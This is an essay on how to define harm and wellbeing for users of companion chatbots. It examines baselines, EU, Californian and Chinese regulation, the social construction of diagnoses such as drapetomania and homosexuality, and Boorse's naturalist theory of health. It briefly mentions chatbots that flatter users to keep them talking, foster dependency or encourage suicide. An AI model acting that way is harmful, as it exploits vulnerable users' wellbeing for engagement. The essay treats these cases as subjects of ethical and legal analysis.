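# Defining harm and wellbeing for users of AI when health and pathology are socially constructed

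## The baseline hidden in definitions of harm and wellbeing

AI developers, researchers and lawmakers commonly ask that AI systems support their users' wellbeing and not harm them. Both demands compare the user's condition with a baseline, which may be a state of health, an ordinary social life, or how things would have gone without the system. Philosophers and sociologists have argued that societies create these standards of health and normality rather than finding them in nature. If they are right, anyone who defines harm to users has to say which standard the definition uses, and why. This problem has become practical with companion chatbots, which hold continuing, personal conversations with users as a friend or partner would. California passed a law on these chatbots in 2025, and China's rules on them took effect in July 2026.

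Marta, an invented user of such a chatbot, is 52 and lives alone. Since last winter she has talked to it from nine to eleven every night. She used to spend most of those evenings watching television, and on Thursdays she played cards with two neighbours, but the card games have ended. She sleeps as well as before, feels less lonely and doesn't want to stop. Is using the chatbot harming her?

Compared with a year ago, she has lost a weekly evening in company and gained some relief from loneliness, so whether she is worse off depends on how we weigh the two. But if one of the neighbours moved away in the spring and the card game would have ended anyway, then compared with the year she would have had without the chatbot, she has mainly lost time watching television. She may well have more conversation than most people her age who live alone. Compared with an ideal of friendship, in which friends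 fall ill and turn up needing something, she falls short, though she probably did before she installed the app. Even if her chatbot leaves her better off than no chatbot would, it may leave her worse off than a better-designed one, which might have asked her in February how the card game was going.

Two people could agree on every fact about Marta and still disagree about whether she is harmed, because they use different baselines for comparison. In some cases the choice of baseline makes no difference. If a chatbot encourages a healthy young man to kill himself and he does, he is worse off than he was before, than he would have been otherwise, and than his peers. Marta's case is harder because these comparisons lead to different conclusions.

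### The terms

A *baseline* is the state we compare a person's condition to when we say that they are harmed, ill or doing well. It can be the person's own earlier state, the state they would otherwise be in, the state of other people, or a standard that perhaps nobody meets. *Harm* to a user is a condition that the AI system helped bring about and that leaves the user worse off than the baseline. Some philosophers hold that harming someone means putting them in a bad state, such as pain, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. They still need a line between bad states and the rest, and that line is their baseline.

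*Wellbeing* is how well a person's life is going for that person. It differs from passing mood and from health, since someone with diabetes may be living very well. A developer who promises to support users' wellbeing might mean that users will be happier than they were before, happier than people who don't use the product, or closer to some account of a good life. Harm here means being made worse off in wellbeing, so defining it requires some view of what makes a life go well.

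A *pathology* is a condition that we class as a disease or disorder rather than as normal variation or ordinary unhappiness. If the service goes down for a week and Marta is miserable, her misery might be disappointment or a symptom. The classification can have legal consequences. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) discusses self-help chatbots that companies present as wellbeing tools and not as medical devices. A chatbot marketed for specific mental health conditions would probably come under the EU's medical device rules, which cover software intended to treat or alleviate disease. If so, two chatbots could have much the same conversation with the same unhappy person but fall under different legal regimes, because only one company described her state as a disorder.

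In the usual engineering sense, a product is *safe* when its remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft technical standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as a negative event or social development "entailing value damage or loss to people, property, and the environment". A claim of safety therefore needs both a baseline that defines harm and a limit on how much risk of harm to accept. Gipiškis and colleagues say that setting this limit takes moral as well as technical judgment. In the context of the EU's AI law, they say a company's safety engineers and managers should not set it alone and should find out what society as a whole accepts. Engineers in older fields can often look up a threshold in an approved standard,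 but those working on general-purpose AI cannot. Gipiškis and colleagues place the moral judgment late in the process, when a company decides whether to release a model, but deciding which changes count as damage already required a moral judgment.

### Conventional, value-laden, mind-dependent, arbitrary

A baseline can be a human product without being arbitrary. When people assume otherwise, as they often do, they conflate four properties that a baseline need not have together.

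A standard is *conventional* if it holds because people settled on it and a different one would have served about as well. China's rules require companion services to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. California's law requires a break reminder every three hours, and only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The different intervals don't reflect a belief that harm begins at different times in the two places. But the choice is conventional only within limits, since legislators who want a reminder have reasons not to set it at four minutes or fourteen hours.

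A standard is *value-laden* when applying it requires judging something good or bad. Suppose one chatbot talks a user out of a grudge and another talks her out of a friendship. Both change how she feels about someone, but calling the second change harm requires a value judgment. Value judgments need not be conventions. It would be odd to say that agony is bad only because we have agreed to treat it as bad.

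Something is *dependent on minds* if it would not exist without anyone's thoughts or experiences. Marta's loneliness depends on minds in this sense, but it is still a fact about her. She can be mistaken about how lonely she is, and she would still be lonely if everyone else denied it. Money also depends on minds, but through shared acceptance, so a currency can stop being money when people stop accepting it.

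A baseline is *arbitrary* when someone chose it without reasons that favour it over its rivals. Even a purely factual baseline can have this defect. Suppose that a company defines normal use as the median nightly use among its own customers in March, because that figure was already on the dashboard. Calculating the median requires no view of what is good, but the baseline is still arbitrary if nobody can say why those customers, in that month, show how much use is good for anyone. By contrast, a rule in China's measures requires a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to hold her by carrying on the conversation. The rule rests on a value, but it is easy to give reasons why people should be able to end a conversation when they choose. A critic who shows that a baseline is conventional, value-laden or dependent on minds must therefore also show that no reasons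 favour it over its rivals before concluding that it is arbitrary.

### Definitions now in use

Most definitions now in use depend on words such as damage, loss and impairment. These words imply a comparison with a baseline, which the definitions rarely state.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine types and 69 narrower categories, based on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in a public repository. It defines harm as "damage to third-parties" and psychological harm as "impairment" of the mental health of an individual, an organisation or a society. Neither definition describes the undamaged or unimpaired state, and it is hard to guess what unimpaired mental health would be for an organisation.

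In practice, annotators mark a harm as "actual" when news articles, reports or other public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, so the baseline is whatever the journalist or researcher had in mind. Abercrombie and colleagues tested their definitions in nine rounds, which produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, and computed a standard score of agreement between annotators. All the annotators belonged to the working group. A high score would show that they used the words alike, which is useful, but not what baseline they shared or whether it was a good one.

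The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, is more explicit in places. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in full in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A single sentence of the article contains several comparisons:

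- The technique must lead someone to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken". This compares the person with how they would have acted without the technique.
- It must do so by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. An informed decision, as the European Commission explains it, requires knowledge of the options, the risks and benefits of each, and the possible effects of the AI system on one's behaviour. Few people meet that standard when they choose an app.
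- The result must be "significant harm", and here the article names no comparison at all.

To assess whether a practice distorts behaviour, the Commission also draws on EU consumer law, where the test is how the practice would probably affect an "average consumer". This test compares the user with other people, while the article's phrase about what "they" would have decided refers to the user's own decision. Marta at eleven at night may not be much like the average consumer, and the two tests could lead to different results for any user who is lonelier than average.

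Harm that builds up over time also has to be measured from a baseline. Recital 29, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, extends significant harm to harms "accumulated over time". This wording suits a habit of using AI for two hours a night, but it doesn't set a starting point for measuring the accumulation. The Act also defines a "serious incident" partly by "serious harm to a person's health", without describing the healthy state this assumes. In its 2026 report, the European Commission noted that AI companions may fall under Article 5 if they manipulate users or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way. Otherwise, it plans to monitor them and collect further evidence before judging whether the law is adequate. Whoever collects that evidence will have to choose a baseline to recognise harm.

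The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, never defines harm. It covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which implies that people need company of some kind and quantity and that software can provide it. If so, Marta's evenings may be meeting a need. Someone who thinks only people can meet social needs would conclude that hers are going unmet. The operator must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial if "a reasonable person" would take it for a human. This standard is based on an idealised user, so a more credulous one may get no notice. A user can sue over a violation only if she has suffered "injury in fact", an American legal term for an actual rather than hypothetical injury. She can then recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but the statute does not specify whether a lapsed card game would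 count as such an injury.

The law is much more definite about suicide. Operators must maintain a protocol against content that encourages it, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals every year. Nearly every baseline leads to the same judgment in these cases. The text may still change, because a further California Legislature bill, also titled *Companion chatbots*, would amend the section that contains these duties. In July 2026 the bill was before the Assembly's appropriations committee.

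China's rules on AI companions come closest to naming a baseline. The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates them in full into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English. Article 8 forbids "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and damaging "real interpersonal relationships". The baseline is therefore a life among other people, although applying "excessively" still requires a measure of how much catering is normal.

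Two other articles are difficult to apply together without a baseline. Article 10 forbids providers from designing a service with the goal of replacing social interaction, while Article 6 encourages them to develop companionship for the elderly. If nobody visits an old man, a chatbot replaces no social interaction that he would otherwise have had, but it does replace some if the baseline is a life in which his neighbours visit him.

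Whether a provider needs a baseline to apply the two-hour reminder depends on how the rule is read. Latham & Watkins' summary table lists the reminder among the duties owed to users who show signs of excessive dependence, so a provider would first have to judge that Marta was dependent, which requires a baseline. The シティユーワ法律事務所 translation puts it in a separate sentence that covers continuous use by any user, so the provider would only have to measure how long she had been using the service without a break. The translation is better evidence because it gives the full text.

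In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares China's draft rules with the laws of New York and California. 辛 finds that American law lets users decide the degree and form of artificial intimacy and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas the Chinese draft treats intimacy as part of a network of social relations and values. In effect, the American baseline is the user's own choice and the Chinese baseline is a shared view of social life. The contrast is not complete, since California also requires break reminders for minors. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the final Chinese rules still need better definitions and use too uniform a criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They propose also considering a user's mental condition. That could protect people whom an age test misses, but it would also require regulators to define a normal mental condition.

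Better categories would help with part of this. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* called for clearer taxonomies of chatbot harm and stressed the difference between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them and the social context. In Marta's case, the flattery that may keep her talking is a mechanism, and the friendship that may have lapsed as a result is an outcome. But someone still has to choose the baseline against which the lapsed friendship counts as a loss.

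A writer can work out a better definition in steps. The first is to ask whether social construction makes every baseline arbitrary, because if it does, there is little point in going on. The next is to see whether biology can supply a baseline without any dispute about values. If it can't, the writer has to choose what to compare the user with, and then a standard of wellbeing for the comparison, which is harder to choose when the AI can change what the user wants. Both choices need a justification and someone entitled to make them. Only then is it clear what to count. The writer also has to check the effects of the label, because a published label can affect the people it describes. This is a worry with "AI psychosis", an informal name for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. The last step is to test the whole definition by changing the baseline and seeing whether the verdict changes.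 Emotional reliance is a good test case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses that label for attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

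## Working out what social construction does and does not show

We can set out the argument that every baseline is arbitrary in four steps:

1. Social practices produce the categories of health and pathology.
2. Whatever social practices produce could have been otherwise.
3. A baseline that could have been otherwise is arbitrary.
4. Definitions of harm that rest on these categories are therefore arbitrary.

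If the argument is sound, a developer who defines harm to Marta is only recording the habits of their own time and place, and the opposite definition would be no worse.

The argument also depends on a rarely stated assumption that definitions of harm get their baselines from categories of health. Some do, but we can also compare Marta with how she would have fared without the chatbot, which doesn't require deciding how a healthy 52-year-old spends her evenings. This comparison still requires weighing a card game against relief from loneliness, so a critic could try the same argument on standards of wellbeing, and the replies would be much the same.

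### Ideas, conditions and their causes

People who argue about social construction often have different things in mind, so the philosopher Ian Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, separates ideas from objects. Ideas include concepts, classifications and theories. Objects, in his loose sense, include people, conditions, practices and experiences as well as rocks. One of his examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees in Canada, which argues that the classification "woman refugee" came out of legislation and the work of lawyers, social workers, activists and the women themselves. The book would have no point if it argued only that social events drive women from their homes, because everybody knows that already.

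Hacking himself once confused ideas with objects. He wrote that child abuse "is a real evil, and it was so before the concept was constructed", but added that it was nevertheless constructed. He later called this a terrible equivocation, because the evil is what adults do to children, while societies constructed the concept. Adults hurt children long before anyone had the modern concept of abuse, and the corrected remark is a good guide to harm in general.

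Social practices produce the categories of health and pathology in the sense that they produce our ideas of them, which is true but rather obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Metaphysics* (2007) describes it as the ordinary view of concepts that we learn them from our parents along with language, and that they change as science and technology do. Someone who believes that science has found the real divisions in nature can agree with all of this. The date of a label also doesn't prove much about the condition. Doctors named schizophrenia in 1908 and first diagnosed childhood autism in 1943, but Hacking reports a widespread conviction that both existed long before.

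The claim is more interesting when it concerns the conditions themselves, and here the philosopher Sally Haslanger draws another distinction, between causal and constitutive construction. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinds of Social Construction* (2014), a set of notes for a course on race and racism, defines both. Something is *causally* constructed as a member of a kind if social factors play a significant role in giving it the features that put it in that kind. It is *constitutively* constructed if we cannot define the kind without mentioning social relations. Landlords are the standard example of constitutive construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines that every landlord has a mole behind the left ear. Even then, the mole would not make someone a landlord, because being a landlord requires tenants and private property.

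A condition can be causally constructed and still be fully physical. The same encyclopedia entry quotes Ruth Hubbard's observation that being raised as a girl or a boy affects a person's bones, muscles and lungs. The coal industry causes the scarring in a miner's lungs, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion whether he can breathe. Marta's loneliness may likewise have social causes, such as one-person flats and neighbours who move away, but that doesn't make her any less lonely.

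Constitutive construction matters more to anyone writing a definition, because it makes social rules part of what the condition is. For example, one question in the course notes is how the official designation "disabled", which brings rights such as parking permits and special arrangements in education, corresponds to people's actual infirmities. A similar question arises when a clinic records that someone has a disorder. The record depends on a profession authorised to make it, but a person could go a week without sleep whether or not that profession existed.

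A condition that is partly social in origin can still be terrible to have. Hacking thinks that anorexia must be partly a social construction, since it flourishes only in some places and at some times. He also observes that saying so does not help the girls and young women who have it, and that none of the many treatments tried works reliably. The first step of the argument therefore holds for categories. It does not show that sorting suffering into categories produces the suffering, although labels can change the people who receive them.

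### Two diagnoses that changed

Most people who argue that a category of pathology could have been different use historical examples. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, an American physician, coined the name *drapetomania* for a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) quotes a later description that attributes the running away to "an inborn propensity for wanderlust". The baseline for the diagnosis was the enslaved person who stayed. Only someone who took slavery to be the normal condition of these people could see a plainly reasonable decision to escape as a symptom. More than a century later, critics of medicine were citing drapetomania to ridicule the profession's record of excessive diagnosis.

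One of their targets was the diagnosis of homosexuality, which was then still in use. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's official list of psychiatric conditions, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in its first edition (1952) and as a "sexual deviation" in its second (1968). Zachar and Kendler (2012) note in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets* that commitment to a tradition preceded this classification, because religious and legal prohibitions were older than modern psychiatry.

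The evidence behind the diagnosis was poor. According to Drescher, psychiatrists drew their conclusions from patients who had sought treatment, and some theorists relied on studies of prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men with those of 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Even a study this small could refute the prevailing belief that *all* gay men were severely disturbed.

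Reformers also cited the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey. According to Zachar and Kendler, he and his colleagues had reported homosexual activity among 37 per cent of males, which suggested that homosexuality was a normal variation. This was weaker support than Hooker's. Drescher notes that researchers now put Kinsey's more famous figure of 10 per cent closer to 1 to 4 per cent. Even the correct figure could not have shown whether homosexuality was a disease, because some diseases, such as tooth decay, are common, and some rare traits, such as perfect pitch, are not diseases.

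Gay activists won a hearing from the association by disrupting its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. On a panel in 1971, Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings told psychiatrists about the stigma that the diagnosis caused. The association's Nomenclature Committee also had to work out what a mental disorder was. Robert Spitzer, who chaired a subcommittee on the question, reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or came with a general impairment in social functioning. The exceptions were homosexuality and perhaps some of the other "sexual deviations". The committee accepted this test for mental disorder, and on 15 December 1973 the Board of Trustees voted to remove the diagnosis.

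Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum, and in 1974 the members upheld the Board's decision by 58 per cent of some 10,000 votes. Opponents have complained ever since that a vote cannot decide science, although their own side requested it. Drescher adds that the members voted on whether to support the Board's decision and, by extension, the process behind it. That correction is fair, but the vote is not evidence either way about whether the diagnosis was correct, because Hooker's test results would have been the same if 58 per cent had voted to restore it.

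The new test soon drew criticism. The association replaced homosexuality with "Sexual Orientation Disturbance", a diagnosis for people whose same-sex attractions distressed them and who wanted to change, and later with "Ego Dystonic Homosexuality", which it dropped in 1987. Critics had asked whether a person of colour unhappy about their race, or a short person unhappy about their height, should count as mentally ill. Distress is some evidence of a disorder, but healthy people can also feel distressed when others treat them badly. Measuring harm to chatbot users by asking whether they are distressed about their use will raise the same difficulty. Marta, for example, might become distressed only after reading an article about women like her.

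### Whether the categories could have been otherwise

These cases leave little doubt that some categories of pathology are contingent, meaning that they could have been otherwise. They don't show that every product of social practices is contingent. Hacking discusses a dispute over quarks, a type of fundamental particle. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a constructionist history of the subject, holds that physics could have developed just as successfully without quarks. Most physicists think quark theory was inevitable. Both sides accept that people in laboratories, with budgets and rivals, produced the theory.

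A category can therefore have a social history and still be one that almost any society would have reached, because the facts allow few alternatives. That is probably true of fatal blood loss. It is much less likely to be true of "excessively catering to users", which China's rules for AI companions prohibit. A critic has to show separately for each category that it was not inevitable, and this would not be hard for many of the categories in the previous section.

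Showing that something is socially constructed is sometimes too easy to be worth doing. Hacking points out that people call something socially constructed only when others take it for granted. Nobody writes a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve, because nobody thought it was inevitable. California's legislators would learn nothing from hearing that their three-hour break reminder is socially constructed. They might learn more from hearing that the same is true of the idea of ordinary social life that makes an evening with a chatbot look like a loss, since people can easily mistake that idea for a fact of nature.

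### From contingent to arbitrary

The argument fails at the step from "could have been otherwise" to "arbitrary". Hacking himself distinguishes the two. People who call something socially constructed usually start by claiming that it is not inevitable. Many also claim that it is bad, and that we would be better off abolishing or radically changing it, but these further claims need their own support. He ranks constructionists by how far they go. A *historical* constructionist traces how a category came about and may take no view of its merits. An *ironic* one thinks we are stuck with it for now, a *reformist* wants to improve it, and a *revolutionary* sets out to change the world. They all agree that the category is contingent, but they differ on its merits and what to do about it.

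Some things exist only because of human attitudes and practices. The philosopher John Searle calls them *ontologically subjective*, where "ontologically" refers to the way a thing exists. Claims about such things can still be *epistemologically objective*, meaning that we can find out whether they are true without consulting anyone's preferences. Hacking's example is rent. Rent would not exist without people and their institutions, but a tenant who owes $850 on the first of the month owes that amount regardless of how they feel about it.

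Money works in the same way. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* explains that, in Searle's account, shared acceptance gives a piece of paper a status that lets it do things its physical make-up would not, such as settle a debt. Yet Marta can be wrong about how much money is in her purse. She can also be wrong about whether she has been talking to her chatbot for two hours without a break, which she could check with a clock even though Chinese officials chose the two-hour figure.

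This answers the crude view that nothing can be true or false about a category people have made, but it does not show that the category is a good one. Cartwright's diagnosis would pass Searle's test too, since a doctor in 1851 could have established objectively whether a particular man had run away, and how often. We would still reject the diagnosis. A claim that someone meets a standard can be true even when the standard is indefensible, so anyone who defends a baseline for harm to users also has to give reasons for having it.

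The history of psychiatry suggests that such reasons exist, so the diagnoses of homosexuality and drapetomania are evidence against the argument they seem to support. If every contingent baseline were arbitrary, removing homosexuality from the DSM would have been a change of fashion rather than an improvement, and drapetomania would be unfamiliar but not mistaken. A sceptic who accepts both consequences can no longer cite drapetomania as an example of what goes wrong when doctors mistake their society's preferences for facts, because on that view nothing went wrong.

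He might reply that the committee only appeared to have reasons. It adopted a new definition of mental disorder after three years of protest, and the definition gave the result the protesters wanted. Even if Spitzer worked backwards from that result, we would have to judge his test on its merits. The MIT course notes include a warning to constructionists about the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an idea merely because of where it came from. Spitzer's test applied to every diagnosis in the manual, so it did more than help one group, and when it proved too crude, people could say exactly how.

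Another common criticism discussed in the notes is that belief in a category supports an unjust social order. The notes express doubt that this counts against the truth of the belief, and it probably doesn't. But the writers of a safety policy choose its definitions partly for their effects. If a definition of unhealthy chatbot use mostly picked out lonely people and made them easier to shame, that would be a reason to replace it, even if everyone applied it accurately.

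Some people try to defend the argument by claiming that all facts, or all standards of reasoning, are constructions. Paul Boghossian is a leading critic of this view. In his essay *What is social construction?* (2001), he explains that a socially constructed thing depends on contingent features of our societies. If we had had other needs, values or interests, we might have built it differently or not at all. He contrasts such things with those that exist independently of us. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), he argues that some facts about what it is rational to believe hold regardless of what a society accepts.

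Someone who wants to show that all baselines are arbitrary should care whether standards of reasoning are arbitrary too, because she hopes to persuade people who don't already agree with her. If those standards were arbitrary, anyone who reasoned differently would have no reason to accept her conclusion, or to treat what psychiatrists did in 1973 as evidence for it.

This objection may affect few constructionists. Hacking could find hardly anyone who said that everything is socially constructed, and he observes that Searle attacks the position at length without naming anyone who holds it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes notes that constructionists can be realists or anti-realists, so a constructionist can believe in a world that doesn't depend on us. Most critics of psychiatric labels claim only that particular categories are constructed, and they rely on other facts in the ordinary way.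 They then have to explain why they doubt one set of claims and not the other.

### Ontological gerrymandering

In 1985 the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch accused constructionists who studied social problems of *ontological gerrymandering*, or drawing the boundary between the real and the constructed wherever it suited their explanation. The term comes from gerrymandering in politics, which is drawing electoral districts so that one's own side wins. *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?* (Puddephatt, 2021) defines ontological gerrymandering as treating certain people's claims as socially constructed while making realist claims about social conditions.

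Drapetomania is an example of this. A historian might say that enslaved people ran away for the same good reasons before and after 1851, and that only the doctor's description was new. She concludes that the explanation for the diagnosis must lie in the doctor's society, not in the people he diagnosed. This is surely correct, but her explanation depends on treating the reasons for running away as plain fact, even though she treats the diagnosis as a construction.

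The charge is more serious against a critic who says that labels harm people. Suppose a clinic tells Marta that she is emotionally reliant on her chatbot. A critic objects that the label is a social product and that it harms her. It makes her ashamed, her sister begins to check up on her, and she stops mentioning the part of the day she most enjoys. These effects would matter. But when the critic calls them harm, he means that Marta is worse off than she would have been without the label, and that shame and surveillance are bad for her. So he is relying on a baseline and a view of wellbeing, and he learned both in some society. If being learned in a society makes a baseline arbitrary, the clinic can dismiss his baseline for the same reason he dismissed the clinic's.

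When Kameny and Gittings described the stigma that the diagnosis caused, a psychiatrist in the 1971 audience could likewise have answered that stigma is harmful only by the activists' own baseline, which was as arbitrary as everybody else's. Anyone who accepted the four-step argument would have had no reply, so the argument would have been useless to the people who most needed to criticise the diagnosis.

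Mozersky (2019), in *Nominalism, Contingency, and Natural Structure*, finds a comparable tension in the philosophy of science. Mozersky argues that we cannot hold both that science is variable and open to revision and that the world has no structure of its own, although the two ideas seem to fit well together.

The strictest constructionist reply to the charge of gerrymandering, which Puddephatt also describes, is to report every party's claims without judging whether any of them are true. A researcher could trace how worry about AI companions spread, who promoted it and which laws followed, without saying whether the companions hurt anyone. This is a respectable way to do research, but it can't help someone who has to decide whether Marta is harmed, because the researcher withholds judgment on the critic's claim as well as the clinic's. It is also hard to apply consistently, because even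 reporting that a senator made a certain claim in March means asserting a fact about the senator.

Barry Barnes and David Bloor, sociologists who accept the name "relativist", have a different answer. As Hacking reports, they hold that relativists must still sort out their own beliefs and actions, using a critical version of their own culture's standards. A critic who followed them could say that the clinic's label harms Marta by such standards. But a critical version of a standard is one that somebody has examined and, where necessary, revised. If some revisions can be better than others, then a standard isn't arbitrary just because it comes from a particular culture, and the critic has given up the assumption that caused the problem.

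A more promising reply is to admit drawing a boundary and defend where it lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist metaphysics describes Andrea Westlund's work on psychiatric accounts of battered women. Twentieth-century psychiatrists explained these women's situation by hysteria, masochism, self-defeating personality disorder or codependency. Such diagnoses direct attention to the woman's psychology and away from the batterer's need for power and control. Westlund and others argue that there is little or no good evidence for a number of these disorders, but accept that many victims of domestic violence suffer from major depression. Their boundary thus separates self-defeating personality disorder from depression. This isn't gerrymandering as long as they require the same kind of evidence for both diagnoses.

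The critic can also argue from the clinic's own standard, without any baseline of his own. If the clinic says that reliance is harmful because it causes distress and damages relationships, he can point out that the label has distressed Marta and damaged her relationship with her sister. This is often the quickest way to win such an argument, but it proves only that the clinic's practice is inconsistent with its standard. The clinic could respond by dropping the label or by changing its standard to exclude this kind of distress.

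### Contingency, power and the burden of justification

The argument does not fully support its conclusion, but it does show that anyone who defines harm needs more than a baseline's official status to justify it, because categories of pathology are often contingent. In 1960, a conscientious person who consulted the DSM would have found homosexuality listed as a disorder. A developer who copies today's manual into a safety policy also copies any mistakes that remain in it. The manual may well be the best source available, but that depends on the quality of its evidence, which a developer can check for the categories that matter to the product.

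The phrase "socially constructed" leaves out who had the power to do the constructing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* recommends thinking in the form "X socially constructs Y", and remarks that philosophers have paid comparatively little attention to X. In the case of homosexuality, X was the psychiatric profession, whose members had mainly seen gay people who were patients. The people who could have corrected them had strong reasons to keep quiet. When the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke about discrimination against gay psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's 1972 meeting, he appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because coming out could have damaged his career.

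With chatbots, the company that writes the definition usually also holds the records of conversations, and it makes or loses money depending on where it sets the limit. A company that sells companionship benefits if two hours a night counts as normal, while a therapist who treats excessive use has an interest in a stricter limit. Such interests are a good reason to look for evidence that the definition's writer did not want to find, and to ask whether the users concerned had any chance to object. They do not show that the definition is wrong, and concluding that they do would repeat the genetic fallacy.

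The remaining conclusion is that anyone who uses a baseline to classify other people should be able to say why it is better than the alternatives, and should have stronger reasons when more depends on it. A diagnosis in Marta's medical file needs much more justification than a reminder she can dismiss. A critic can point out that these reasons are missing without having a baseline of his own, but if he says that the definition harms people, he needs one and has to justify it just as the clinic does.

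A developer also cannot avoid value judgments by declining to define harm. The chatbot will still have some rule, written or learned, for when to continue a conversation and when to suggest going to bed. Without a definition, that rule may reflect whatever kept earlier users talking, in which case someone has chosen how much use to encourage without having to defend the choice. A definition would be easier to defend if biology could settle what normal human functioning is, because its writer could then appeal to facts about human beings instead of values.

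## Checking whether biology can supply the baseline

Naturalists about health believe that biological facts alone determine who is healthy and who is ill. If they are right, a developer could define harm without any opinion on how people ought to live. A chatbot would harm a user when it left part of the user's body or mind working worse than is normal for humans. Normativists believe that calling a condition a disease always includes a judgment that it is bad to have.

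### Boorse's four clauses

The philosopher Christopher Boorse has defended the best-known naturalist theory, the biostatistical theory, since the 1970s. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, sets it out in four clauses:

1. The *reference class* is the group with which we compare an individual. Its members share one natural functional design, which in practice means that they belong to the same species, sex and age group.
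2. A *normal function* of a part or process is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. *Health* is a matter of readiness: whenever the usual occasion arises, each part of the body or mind can do all its normal work with at least typical efficiency.
4. A *disease* is a state inside the individual that pushes one or more of these abilities below the typical level.

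The first clause is needed because people differ in ways unrelated to illness. Being unable to walk means something is wrong with an adult but not with a baby. The second separates functions from side effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping typically helps keep anyone alive. The third concerns readiness, so a haemophiliac who never cuts himself still has a disease. It also requires "at least" typical efficiency, so a marathon runner's unusual heart is healthy. Boorse uses "disease" broadly enough to include broken bones and gunshot wounds. He later preferred "pathological condition", the term used in the PhilArchive abstract of his 2014 *A Second Rebuttal on Health*.

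In Boorse's view, none of this requires a value judgment. What kidneys contribute to survival is a causal question, and how efficiently most kidneys do it is a statistical one. The theory also explains why medical lists of diseases don't match lists of things people dislike. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots. The inability to regrow a leg is not a disease, although most people would like that ability, because humans typically can't do it. Cowpox was a disease even though it could save a person's life during a smallpox epidemic. Whether a doctor should treat a disease is a separate question, and Boorse agrees that it involves values.

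Boorse also admits that his account involves two choices. The first is which end to treat as the highest. Organisms behave in ways that serve many ends at once, including the survival of their genes and of their species, so a biologist's interests partly determine the answer. Boorse picks individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to. The second choice is how far below average a function must fall to count as diseased, and he says that this distance "can only be conventionally chosen". He thinks it rarely matters, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. But Catita, Águas and Morgado (2020), in *Normality in medicine*, relay the objection that the effects of such cutoffs add up across functions. If the lowest 5 per cent on each function count as diseased, and we test ten functions that vary independently, about 40 per cent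 of people (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will have at least one disease.

Even if the theory succeeds, it covers only part of what developers promise when they say they will support users' wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* quotes the World Health Organization's constitution, which defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". Boorse thinks that such positive ideals do depend on values. Doctors who treat diseases are all trying to bring patients back to the same norm, but there are different ways to exceed that norm, and someone has to decide which is worth more because nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their body allows.

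### Kingma on choosing the reference class

In Boorse's theory, whether someone is ill depends on the reference class we compare them with. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what would happen if heavy drinkers had their own reference class. Their damaged livers would be typical of the class, and would therefore count as healthy. Boorse can't reject this class on the grounds that those livers are diseased without arguing in a circle, because his theory is supposed to tell us which livers are diseased. He needs a biological fact that explains why seven-year-old girls can be a reference class and heavy drinkers can't.

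Kingma checks whether "natural", "uniform" or "design" in Boorse's phrase "natural class of organisms of uniform functional design" can supply the baseline, and finds that none can. "Natural" can't mean occurring in nature, because people with pneumonia occur in nature too. It can't mean common either, because short-sightedness is common, while queen bees are rare and surely have a healthy design of their own. Uniformity doesn't help, since people who share a genetic syndrome can be alike enough for doctors to recognise it easily. "Design" can't just mean what the genes determine, because Huntington's disease is genetic, as sex is. If it means whatever natural selection maintains, it includes sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse rejects evolutionary history as a guide to function anyway.

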